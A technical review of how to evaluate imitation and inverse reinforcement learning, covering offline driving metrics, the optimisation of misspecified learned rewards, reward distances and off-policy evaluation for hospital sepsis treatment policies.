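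Even if the expert can recover easily from mistakes, the policy must also learn to recover. In the lane example, the expert could undo any slip in one step, but the learned policy's actions kept it off the lane.

The 100-step drive shows how much recovery from errors matters. Suppose the policy still errs on 1% of expert states but has some chance of getting back on course at each later step.

| Chance of getting back on course at each step | Expected mistakes in 100 steps |
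|---|---|
| 0% | 37.2 |
| 1% | 28.7 |
| 10% | 8.4 |
| 50% | 1.9 |

All four policies have 99% action matching, since the expert in this example never goes off course and the log contains no recoveries.

Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, trains the policy to recover from mistakes. It runs the current policy, asks the expert for the right action in each state the policy reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Adversarial imitation compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's. According to the review in *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023), its loss also grows only linearly with the number of steps. However, halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of demonstrations the guarantee requires, while for behaviour cloning the number only doubles. Neither method can be used in its usual form with a closed hospital log, because DAgger has to run the policy and query the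 expert, and adversarial imitation normally needs a simulator.

### The same steering error, 1 success or 14

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well offline error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 models to steer from camera images in CARLA, an urban driving simulator, while an automated expert supplied the throttle and brake. They varied the training data, network and training procedure, and evaluated the models at several points during training. Each driving test consisted of 25 trips to a destination.

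Two of the models had the same mean squared steering error, 0.0066, in a town they had not seen in training. One completed 1 trip there (4%) and the other completed 14 (56%). Of two other models with similar errors, one completed most trips and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its errors during turns were large but brief, so they had little effect on its average error.

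Codevilla and colleagues then tried different validation data and error measures. The table gives the absolute correlation between each measure and the share of trips completed in the new town. A value of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

| Validation data | Offline measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, with noise added to the expert's driving | Squared error | 0.54 |
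| Front camera and two side cameras | Squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera | Absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Wrong choice among left, straight and right | 0.65 |
| Front camera | Error above 10% of the expert's steering angle | 0.64 |

The largest improvement came from changing the states in the validation data. The side cameras point 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned off course. The added noise pushes the expert off course, so the data also include the recovery. Both bring the validation data closer to the states a flawed policy reaches.

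These correlations leave out the half of the models with the worst offline scores. A narrower range of models usually weakens a correlation, so 0.39 probably understates how well squared error separates good models from very bad ones. The figure is more relevant to a researcher choosing among models that already predict well. Codevilla and colleagues simulated that choice for six design decisions, such as network size, in each of two towns. The option with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, while the option that scored best on the 10% threshold measure drove best in 10.

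They also scored three existing models on real dashboard video, effectively by action matching with four actions (accelerate, brake, left and right). The models matched 78.0%, 81.8% and 83.3% of actions overall. All three matched about 90% when the driver was going straight, but only 32.4%, 49.3% and 50.7% in turns. The gap between the lowest and highest scores was therefore 18 points in turns but only 5 points overall. Nobody ran these models on a road, so the figures don't show which one drives best.

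### Harder routes and weighted errors

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. It tested 82 versions of one driving system on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The versions differed in network, sensors, training time and the proportion of the network randomly switched off during the test. The main outcome was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

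The two measures that had done best with a single front camera did worse here. The 10% threshold measure had a correlation of 0.56 with the driving score, and the left-straight-right measure only 0.22. Part of the drop in the left-straight-right measure may come from a different definition of a turn. Codevilla and colleagues, who reported 0.65 for that measure, used a steering threshold of 0.03, while Aich and colleagues used 0.5, the midpoint of their steering range, which ignores all but large differences. The earlier study also differed in counting completed trips as the outcome and in not letting the models control their speed.

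Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to errors in states where the model is uncertain. They run the model several times on the same input with different parts of the network switched off, and calculate the variance $u_i$ of its predictions. The new measure is a weighted sum of ordinary error measures, each with its errors multiplied by a power of this variance:

$$\mathrm{UWE} = \sum_k \beta_k \, \mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i^{\,\eta}\, L_k(a_i, \hat a_i)\big]$$

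Here $L_k$ is an error measure such as absolute error, $\beta_k$ is its weight, and $\eta$ controls the influence of uncertainty. The correlation with the driving score rose to 0.69, from 0.61 for the best earlier measure. Estimating uncertainty from several separately trained models raised the correlation to 0.80. These figures would be somewhat too high if the same 82 models were used both to tune and to test the weights.

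The measure worked about as well when one model's uncertainty set the weights for all the others, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 for two choices of that model. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from identifying difficult states in the log, whichever model is being scored. A hospital could do something similar by giving more weight to hours in which several models disagree about treatment, but this would still test only states that arose under clinicians' decisions.

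Aich and colleagues also drove small remote-controlled cars in the real world. On short tests with traffic lights and crossing objects, the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every outcome. On longer outdoor routes, it predicted completed trips best, but the ordinary error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better. The advantage of weighting may therefore depend on the route and the outcome measured.

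### Scoring where a plan leads

Many newer systems plan a path several seconds ahead, and the traditional offline score is the distance between that path and the one the human driver took. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems tested both offline and in CARLA. For seven systems, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score, with a p-value of 0.43. Recomputing the correlation from the seven pairs of figures they list gives −0.14. Both values are negative, as expected if smaller errors go with better driving, but seven systems are too few to distinguish a moderate relationship from none.

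A planner can also score well with little information about the road. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small network reached state-of-the-art distance error on nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, using only the car's own speed and acceleration. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) attributes much of this to the dataset's simple driving, which lets planners rely on the car's current motion.

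*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a different offline test, which simulates the planned path for a few seconds while the other vehicles follow their recorded paths, and checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or fails to make progress. For eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and the CARLA driving score. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98, so the relationship is probably real but its strength is uncertain. The eight systems also differ in their sensors and training data, which may influence both scores.

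The NAVSIM score still put some systems in the wrong order. SafeDrive ranked third offline but fifth in CARLA, although it had the best offline scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SafeDrive's caution, since CARLA penalises driving too slowly. They suggest that a slightly slow car loses little in a four-second test, but on a full route its delays can accumulate until it misses a green light, waits for the next one and runs out of time. Progress along the route correlated at 0.83 with the driving score, and collision avoidance at only 0.45.

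The results also depend on which models researchers compare. In Aich and colleagues' tests, the NAVSIM score predicted driving less well than their own measure. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 checkpoints from each of two versions of a single system. Offline progress correlated positively with driving performance, but the collision-related scores correlated negatively. Choosing a checkpoint by its collision score would therefore have tended to pick a worse driver, and early stopping based on recorded states carries the same risk. Offline error can still be useful within one family of models. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which offline loss and driving failures were predictably related as the company increased data and computing power, although the relationship did not hold across architectures.

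### Separating unfamiliar images from long drives

Some of the gap may come from the simulator, because a model trained on real camera images may not recognise objects in computer graphics. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this problem from the effects of acting over time by training a converter that makes the network's internal features for unfamiliar images more like those for familiar ones. The converter recovered much of the accuracy lost to the change in images but did not prevent failures when the model drove.

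They then varied the length of the simulation for four planners. The correlation between offline and driving scores fell sharply once the simulation lasted longer than the path the planner predicts. Compounding error would produce this drop, since early deviations have more time to affect a longer drive. Zhao and colleagues give the broader explanation that training rewards a good match over the whole predicted path, while a car in traffic follows only the beginning before it plans again. Four planners are a small sample for estimating the size of the effect.

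They also changed how three of the planners choose among candidate paths, without retraining the planners. The new rule estimates each path's value only as far ahead as the planner predicts, and keeps the previous path unless a new one looks better. In traffic that reacts to the car, this rule and the image converter together raised the three planners' driving scores from 45.3 to 62.7, 31.9 to 54.0, and 60.0 to 79.1. Much of a policy's driving performance therefore depends on how it turns predictions into a sequence of actions.

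Distribution shift explains only part of the gap between offline and driving scores. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that offline scores often penalise valid alternatives to the expert's choice and do not account for how other road users react. Driving scores also depend on the simulator and on the controller that turns a path into steering. Wang and colleagues put the variation between repeated CARLA runs of the same model at about 5 points, so a weak correlation between offline and driving scores can partly reflect noise in the driving test.

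### What changes when a policy pursues a learned reward

The size of the gap in driving does not carry over directly to hospitals. A car makes many decisions per minute, while the sepsis study had at most 20 per patient. If clinicians review each recommendation, they can also correct a mistake before it leads to others.

Batch IRL adds a risk that the driving studies mostly don't test. A cloned policy leaves the expert's states because of errors, but a re-optimised policy may leave them because the learned reward is higher elsewhere. Suppose the learned reward is 0.9 for each step of normal driving and 1 for each step parked in a lay-by, whose only entrance is at step 10 of a 100-step route. The expert never stopped there, so the log contains no data that could correct the value of 1. A planner maximising this reward follows the expert for nine steps, turns into the lay-by at the tenth and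 stays there.

This policy disagrees with the expert in one of the 100 expert states, so its action matching is 99%. It then spends 91 of the 100 steps doing the wrong thing, compared with 37 for the clone that never recovers. Both results are within the bound of 100, but the planner's error is systematic because optimisation searches for states where the reward is too high. A cautious offline algorithm might keep the policy out of the lay-by, but only by overriding the reward.

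A simulator would help to correct this reward during learning. Many IRL methods raise the reward of the expert's behaviour and lower the reward of the current policy's behaviour. Once the policy started parking in the lay-by, the next update would lower the reward for parking there. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) describes this as a general advantage of interactive methods, which train on states the policy itself reaches and so can learn to recover from mistakes. With only a log, training never includes the car in the lay-by. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) offers a partial substitute for testing by adding generated images of states the car might reach to the recorded ones. To do the same, a hospital would need a reliable model of how patients respond to unusual treatment.

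Pursuing a reward can also make a policy safer than a clone. A clone has no examples to follow in an unfamiliar state, but a planner with a correct reward and an accurate model of the environment can work out how to recover. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, demonstrated this in a small simulated task where an agent moves down a branching tree and earns a high reward for staying on the leftmost path. The expert demonstrates that path perfectly, but the learner has "shaky hands" and takes a random action 20% of the time, though it can return by moving back up the tree. The cloned policy could not recover after leaving the path, while a policy trained by IRL returned to it and earned more reward.

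The IRL method in this experiment learned by acting in the simulator, so it could learn how to return to the expert's path and adjust the reward for the states it reached. Wu and Choudhury place AVRIL, which learns from a log alone, among the methods that suffer from distribution shift. The task also required little understanding of the expert's goals. The learned reward only had to be higher on the expert's path than elsewhere, and a reward that simply marks the expert's recorded actions would also meet that requirement.

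## Tests that examine the reward itself

Even if a learned reward differed very little on average from the clinicians' true reward across all the steps in a hospital's log, it could still be unsafe to optimise, because a planner can steer towards the few situations where the difference is large. Other tests use the reward, measure its distance from the true reward, or check it against the set of rewards that fit the data. Most need a simulator or the true reward, and hospitals usually have neither.

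### Low average error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove two results about the average error of a learned reward. Let $D$ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. The error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a) - R_E(s,a)|}{\text{range}(R_E)}\right]$$

where the range is the gap between the highest and lowest true reward. They scale regret to run from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

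The first result is reassuring. If every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data, a small enough error guarantees regret below any chosen level $L$. As the error shrinks to zero, the learned reward has to approach the true one everywhere, and eventually its best policies are also good under the true reward. The difficulty is how small the error must be. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper on LessWrong gives a sufficient condition, which is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt 2$:

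$$\epsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}(J_{R_E})}{\text{range}(R_E)}\cdot \min_{s,a} D(s,a)\cdot L$$

The permitted error is proportional to the frequency of the rarest state-action pair, which is tiny in any realistic log.

The second result is that for any error, however small, some data distributions allow a reward with that error to produce high regret. The proof takes a bad policy whose transitions are rare in the data and raises the reward on those transitions until that policy becomes the best one under the learned reward. Suppose the lane log also includes a few careless drivers, and that drifting and staying off the lane together make up 0.1% of its steps. A learned reward is correct for steering and returning but too high by 1 for the other two actions, so its average error is $0.001 \times 1 = 0.001$. Under this reward, drifting out and staying off forever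 is worth $2 + 9 = 11$, and driving like the expert is worth 9.57. The planner therefore leaves the lane at once and never returns, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward.

If the rarer of the two actions makes up 0.05% of this log, guaranteeing a scaled regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.00003. The first result doesn't apply to a log of the expert alone, because some actions never occur in it. The earlier reward of 0.95 for staying off the lane has zero error on such a log.

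Penalising departures from a reference policy, as BC regularisation does, doesn't remove the problem. The learned reward must then overrate the bad policy by enough to outweigh the penalty, so the bad transitions have to be rarer to keep the average error the same. If the reward must overrate them by 20 instead of 1, transitions that make up 0.005% of the data still add only 0.001 to the average error. The penalty also weakens the reassuring result, because a small enough error now guarantees only that the new policy has less regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy isn't already optimal for the true reward with the penalty.

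These worst-case results show that a harmful reward with a low error exists, but Fluri does not establish how often real training produces one. The results still rule out certifying a reward by its average error on the log alone, unless that error is extremely small relative to the frequency of the rarest transitions.

### Retraining in a simulator

If researchers have a simulator and know the true reward, they can train a new policy on the learned reward alone and measure its regret under the true reward. Because the planner searches for states with high learned reward, this test can expose overrated states. Overrating a state may barely affect an average over the log, yet ruin the new policy's performance if the planner finds that state.

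*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* uses this test for its maze and kitchen tasks. For two tasks with more dimensions, pushing a T-shaped block into place and handling a pen with a robot hand, the researchers instead collected equal numbers of good and bad trajectories and checked whether the reward could tell them apart.

The maze and kitchen results include an error that action matching could not have revealed. As in AVRIL, the method learns Q-values from the expert's actions, which determine them only up to an unknown constant in each state. These constants don't affect action matching, but skipping the later stage that estimates them lowered performance in the retraining tests. One likely reason is that the constants act as a shaping potential, and a potential that isn't zero in terminal states can change which policy is best.

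Sorting trajectories is a weaker test because the researchers choose the trajectories in advance. If none of them includes a car parked in the overrated lay-by from the driving example, the reward can sort them all correctly and still lead a planner to park there. Sorting can also disagree with a direct comparison of rewards. On the block-pushing task, the reward learned by an earlier method, Offline ML-IRL, had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the true reward over individual steps but sorted only 42.7% of trajectories correctly, when guessing would give 50%. Rewards that agree moderately on single steps may not agree when added up over a trajectory.

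Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that retraining takes a lot of computation and makes a bad reward hard to distinguish from a bad planner. Training another policy on the true reward with the same planner helps to separate the two, and training one on a dummy reward shows how much of the performance is possible without a learned reward. Even a perfect result applies only to the environment tested. The reward of 0.8 for staying off the lane would pass with zero regret, because returning to the lane always works in that environment.

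### Changing the dynamics

A reward that only restates the expert's policy can pass a retraining test in the original environment but fails when the right action changes, as in the lane example with reversed controls. Similarly, if a hospital received an inactive batch of vasopressor, the soft-optimal policy for a log-policy reward would keep giving the drug as often as before.

Demonstrations under one set of dynamics do not reveal some errors in a learned reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures how much these errors matter under other dynamics, using random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method learned from 100 expert trajectories, and the researchers then measured its largest loss of true value across 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The training dynamics came from a group of ten, which either all differed about equally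 or were a mixture of similar and very different ones. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

| Method | Ten equally different dynamics | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative dynamics | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, using all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME (imitation across several dynamics) | 4.91 | 24.47 |

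When demonstrations came from only one set of dynamics, the learned reward transferred worse than a clone. A log from a single ward has the same limitation, although the random problems may not resemble medicine. RIME, which learns a single policy and no reward, did well in the first column, so good performance in new conditions doesn't prove that a reward is correct either. Tests in new conditions also need a comparison with a strong imitation method.

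The choice of new conditions also matters. When the researchers built ten sets of dynamics that all revealed the same information about the reward, every method performed similarly. Testing a reward under such dynamics would not expose its hidden errors. In a separate maze task, their method often chose mazes in which the goals were unreachable. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the other squares it could reach were all equally rewarding. Conditions in which the expert cannot succeed can therefore help test a reward. Testing will still miss any error that has no visible effect under the dynamics chosen.

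### Distances from the true reward

A reward distance compares the learned reward with the true one without training a policy. Subtracting one reward from the other is not enough because, apart from the problem of scale, two rewards close to zero can differ very little and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). EPIC first removes any shaping by computing

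$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. If shaping has added $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward, the averages subtract the same amount. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) summarises, EPIC ignores differences of scale, constant shifts and shaping.

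STARC (standardised reward comparison) is a family of distances that also ignores how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, as long as the average is the same. One version picks any policy $\pi$ and replaces the reward with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

This is how much better it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ throughout. STARC then rescales both results to the same size and measures the distance between them.

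We can calculate both distances by hand for the lane rewards. For the EPIC values below, we treat all states and actions as equally likely. For the STARC values, we use the expert's policy as $\pi$ and a scale on which 1 means the two rewards are opposite.

| Learned reward | Action matching | Regret | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for staying off the lane | 95.2% | 2.67 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
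| 0.8 for staying off the lane | 100% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| True reward with shaping | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 when steering slips, 0 when it doesn't | 100% | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The second reward passes action matching and retraining, but it is far from the true reward under both distances because they account for how it ranks suboptimal policies. For instance, among drivers who always drift out of the lane, it ranks one who stays out above one who comes back.

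STARC and EPIC give different results for the last reward. With the original car's dynamics, it has the same averages as the true reward, so the STARC distance between them is zero. But after a change to better tyres, this reward led the car to spend half its time off the lane. A STARC distance of zero is therefore reliable only for the dynamics used to calculate it. EPIC doesn't depend on the dynamics, but its averages include transitions that can't happen, such as a patient going from perfect health to deep shock in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that a learned reward may be inaccurate on these transitions because its training data contained none of them.

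Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on the worst regret that optimising the learned reward could cause, including when the planner stops before reaching the best policy. EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of regret. EPIC's original guarantee covers only optimal policies, although in experiments its distance also predicted how well policies trained on learned rewards performed in unseen environments.

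Neither distance can certify a reward learned from hospital records, because both require the true reward for comparison. They are most useful for testing an IRL method in a simulator before applying it to patients.

### What an offline log can determine

Another approach is to stop looking for a single reward and describe all the rewards that fit. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study this for an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given state at a given time step. An offline log shows where the logged actions lead but not where the others would have led, so many sets of transition probabilities are consistent with it. They define two sets of rewards:

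- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every set of transition probabilities consistent with the log.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one of them.

The true set of compatible rewards lies between an inner set and an outer set, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter limits can be derived from the log. A candidate reward is therefore certainly compatible if it is in the inner set, certainly incompatible if it is outside the outer set, and undecided otherwise.

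In the lane problem, suppose the log covers only the expert and includes some slips. It shows where steering and returning lead, but not drifting or staying off. The same definitions give these verdicts:

| Candidate reward | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 for the expert's actions, −1 for all others | Certainly compatible |
| The true reward | Undecided |
| 0.8 for staying off the lane | Undecided |
| 0.95 for staying off the lane | Certainly incompatible |

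The last reward fails even under the assumption most favourable to it, that staying off never brings the car back. Staying off for one step and then driving like the expert is worth $0.95 + 0.9 \times 8.61 = 8.70$, more than the 8.61 for returning at once. An expert maximising this reward would therefore have stayed off, but the logged expert returned. We can reject a reward that scored 95.2% on action matching using the same log, without a simulator or the true reward.

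The true reward is not certain to fit the log. Under it, drifting would be better than steering if drifting always kept the car in the lane, and the log can't rule this out because the expert never drifts. Only rewards such as the first one, which restates the expert's policy, are certain to fit. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the log comes from the expert alone, every reward that is certain to fit gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. A reward that penalises each dose of vasopressor could never meet this condition in states where clinicians always treat, because waiting would have the higher immediate reward. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that expert-only data push IRL towards behaviour cloning.

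A second log can help if the people who produced it sometimes acted differently from the expert. Once researchers know where an alternative action leads, some certainly compatible rewards can favour it in the short term, provided it leads somewhere different from the expert's action. For finite logs, Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO allows for errors in the estimated transition probabilities by shrinking the inner set and enlarging the outer one, so that its verdicts hold with high probability. They propose it as a sanity check on rewards from other IRL methods and applied it to highway driving data. Their guarantees apply to problems with a limited number of distinct states, so a hospital would first have to group its patients into categories.

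### Reporting a range of rewards

A wide set of rewards can still be useful. Suppose again that a clinician's reward is 1 for each hour on target minus an unknown penalty per dose. The clinician treats one group of patients, for whom the drug's expected benefit is 0.9, and waits with another group, for whom the drug is less likely to work and its expected benefit is 0.3. If the clinician is optimal and the predicted benefits are correct, the penalty lies between 0.3 and 0.9.

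An IRL method that returns one reward might report a penalty of 0.5, even though 0.4 and 0.8 also match every decision in the log. Computing the full range of matching penalties shows which recommendations depend on the value chosen. If a new drug has an expected benefit of 1.9, every penalty in the range favours giving it. If the benefit is 0.6, penalties below 0.6 favour treatment and those above favour waiting, so the log doesn't determine which is better. A hospital could follow the recommendation in the first case and leave the second to its clinicians. Using the range protects against ambiguity in the data but not against wrong assumptions, such as leaving side effects out of the reward.

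Real clinicians also make mistakes and disagree, so there may be no sensible reward that makes them all optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow each demonstrator $k$ to fall short of the best policy by up to a stated amount $\epsilon_k$. With the occupancy $d_k$ as the share of time a demonstrator spends in each state taking each action, the compatible rewards are those that satisfy

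$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \qquad \text{for every demonstrator } k$$

where the maximum is over all policies' occupancies. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set can shrink but never grow. Kim and colleagues prove that it must shrink if the newcomer tries enough new state-action pairs and has a small enough $\epsilon_k$. The demonstrators don't have to be good at everything. A set of specialists can rule out wrong rewards that none of them could rule out alone.

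One test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 teleporting shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. It measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy method that pooled the same demonstrations, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. The pooled method fits the most common behaviour, which here comes from demonstrators who don't know most of the shortcuts.

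A low shortfall is weak evidence on its own, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so gives a shortfall of zero. Adding demonstrators doesn't remove constant rewards from the compatible set. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy. Their second experiment used a test that a constant reward can't pass. A language model learned to score solutions to arithmetic problems from demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. With all five demonstrators, it scored a correct solution above a nearly correct one in 75.2% of cases, compared with 50% for a constant reward.

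For hospitals, the main obstacle is choosing $\epsilon_k$. If it is too small, the set may exclude the clinicians' true reward, and if it is too large, almost any reward fits. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning it when it is unknown. This may work for predicting behaviour, but an auditor cannot assume how far clinicians fall short, because the audit is meant to find that out. An auditor could instead repeat the analysis with several values of $\epsilon_k$ and report which conclusions hold for all of them.

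### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from data that a different policy produced. Researchers don't have to try the policy on patients, but they do have to choose a reward to score it with. If they use the learned reward, they estimate how much learned reward the policy would earn, and a policy that stays in a state the learned reward overrates would score well. If they use survival instead, they may find out whether the policy would save lives, but not whether the learned reward captures what the clinicians were pursuing. A policy could score poorly on survival even if that goal was inferred correctly, for instance if clinicians aim for a blood pressure that doesn't improve survival.

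The log also limits how accurate the estimate can be. The standard approach, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

If the policy picks one treatment with certainty in each state, a single mismatch with the recorded treatment makes a patient's weight zero and removes that patient from the estimate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed this effect in sepsis records from MIMIC-III, using a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death.

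| Policy | Test patients | Patients who count | Average stay of those who count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 3,855 | 25 | 3.7 steps |
| Clinicians' most common action in each state | 3,855 | 167 | 6 steps |

The average stay in the data was 13 steps, so the few patients who count toward the estimate are also unusual. This can produce absurd results. With one estimator, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform all the others, including the clinicians' policy, because the only patients whose records agreed with it had needed neither treatment and were at lower risk to begin with.

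Estimates from a model of the patients had less random variation but were far too optimistic. The learned policy's estimated value was about 70, although a value of 50 would already mean that nobody died. A simpler check, used in earlier studies, plots mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the patient received. For the learned policy, mortality was lowest where the doses agreed, but this is weak evidence for the policy because random treatment and no treatment produced curves of the same shape. That shape arises largely because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often.

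*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes the same problem in medical records, which cover few of the possible combinations of state and action and come from policies other than the one under evaluation. Gottesman and colleagues recommend checking how many patients contribute to an estimate and evaluating only policies close to what physicians already do. For batch IRL, this means that off-policy evaluation is most reliable for policies a clone could also have produced and least reliable where a learned reward would lead to different treatment.

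### Which tests a hospital can still run

A hospital with only a log of past treatments can't measure a learned reward's average error, its distance from the true reward, or the regret it leads to. The hospital can retrain a policy in a simulator built from the log, but the results depend on guesswork wherever the policy chooses treatments that clinicians rarely gave. Three tests need no simulator: dummy-reward controls, expert review, and, for policies close to current practice, off-policy evaluation with survival as the reward.

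The hospital can also run the check by Lazzati and colleagues if it groups patients into a manageable number of states and allows for imperfect clinicians. The check can reject a reward even if the policy trained on it matches most of the clinicians' actions. If the log isn't enough to decide whether to reject a reward, the hospital can report a range of rewards and the treatment decisions that are the same under all of them.

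Reward distances have a limited use without the true reward. Suppose two training runs, or two IRL methods, produce rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$. Because EPIC and STARC distances obey the triangle inequality,

$$d(R_1,R_2) \le d(R_1,R_E) + d(R_E,R_2)$$

If the two learned rewards are 0.4 apart, at least one must be 0.2 or more from the true reward, whatever it is. A small distance proves much less, since both methods could have made the same mistake. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's readable reward for hypotension would be a good candidate for this comparison, since its middle range changed from one run to the next.

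Hospital records may also allow a test under changed dynamics. Suppose a hospital switched to a faster-acting vasopressor. Researchers could learn a reward from the records before the switch, estimate the new drug's effects from the records after it, and use both to predict how clinicians would change the timing of treatment. A clone trained on the old records, or a log-policy reward, would predict the old timing. If the learned reward predicted the new timing better than either, that would suggest it captures something about the clinicians' goals. Unlike ordinary action matching, this test gives no credit for repeating what clinicians did before. But it still scores agreement with clinicians in the states they produced, and their habits may have changed for other reasons.
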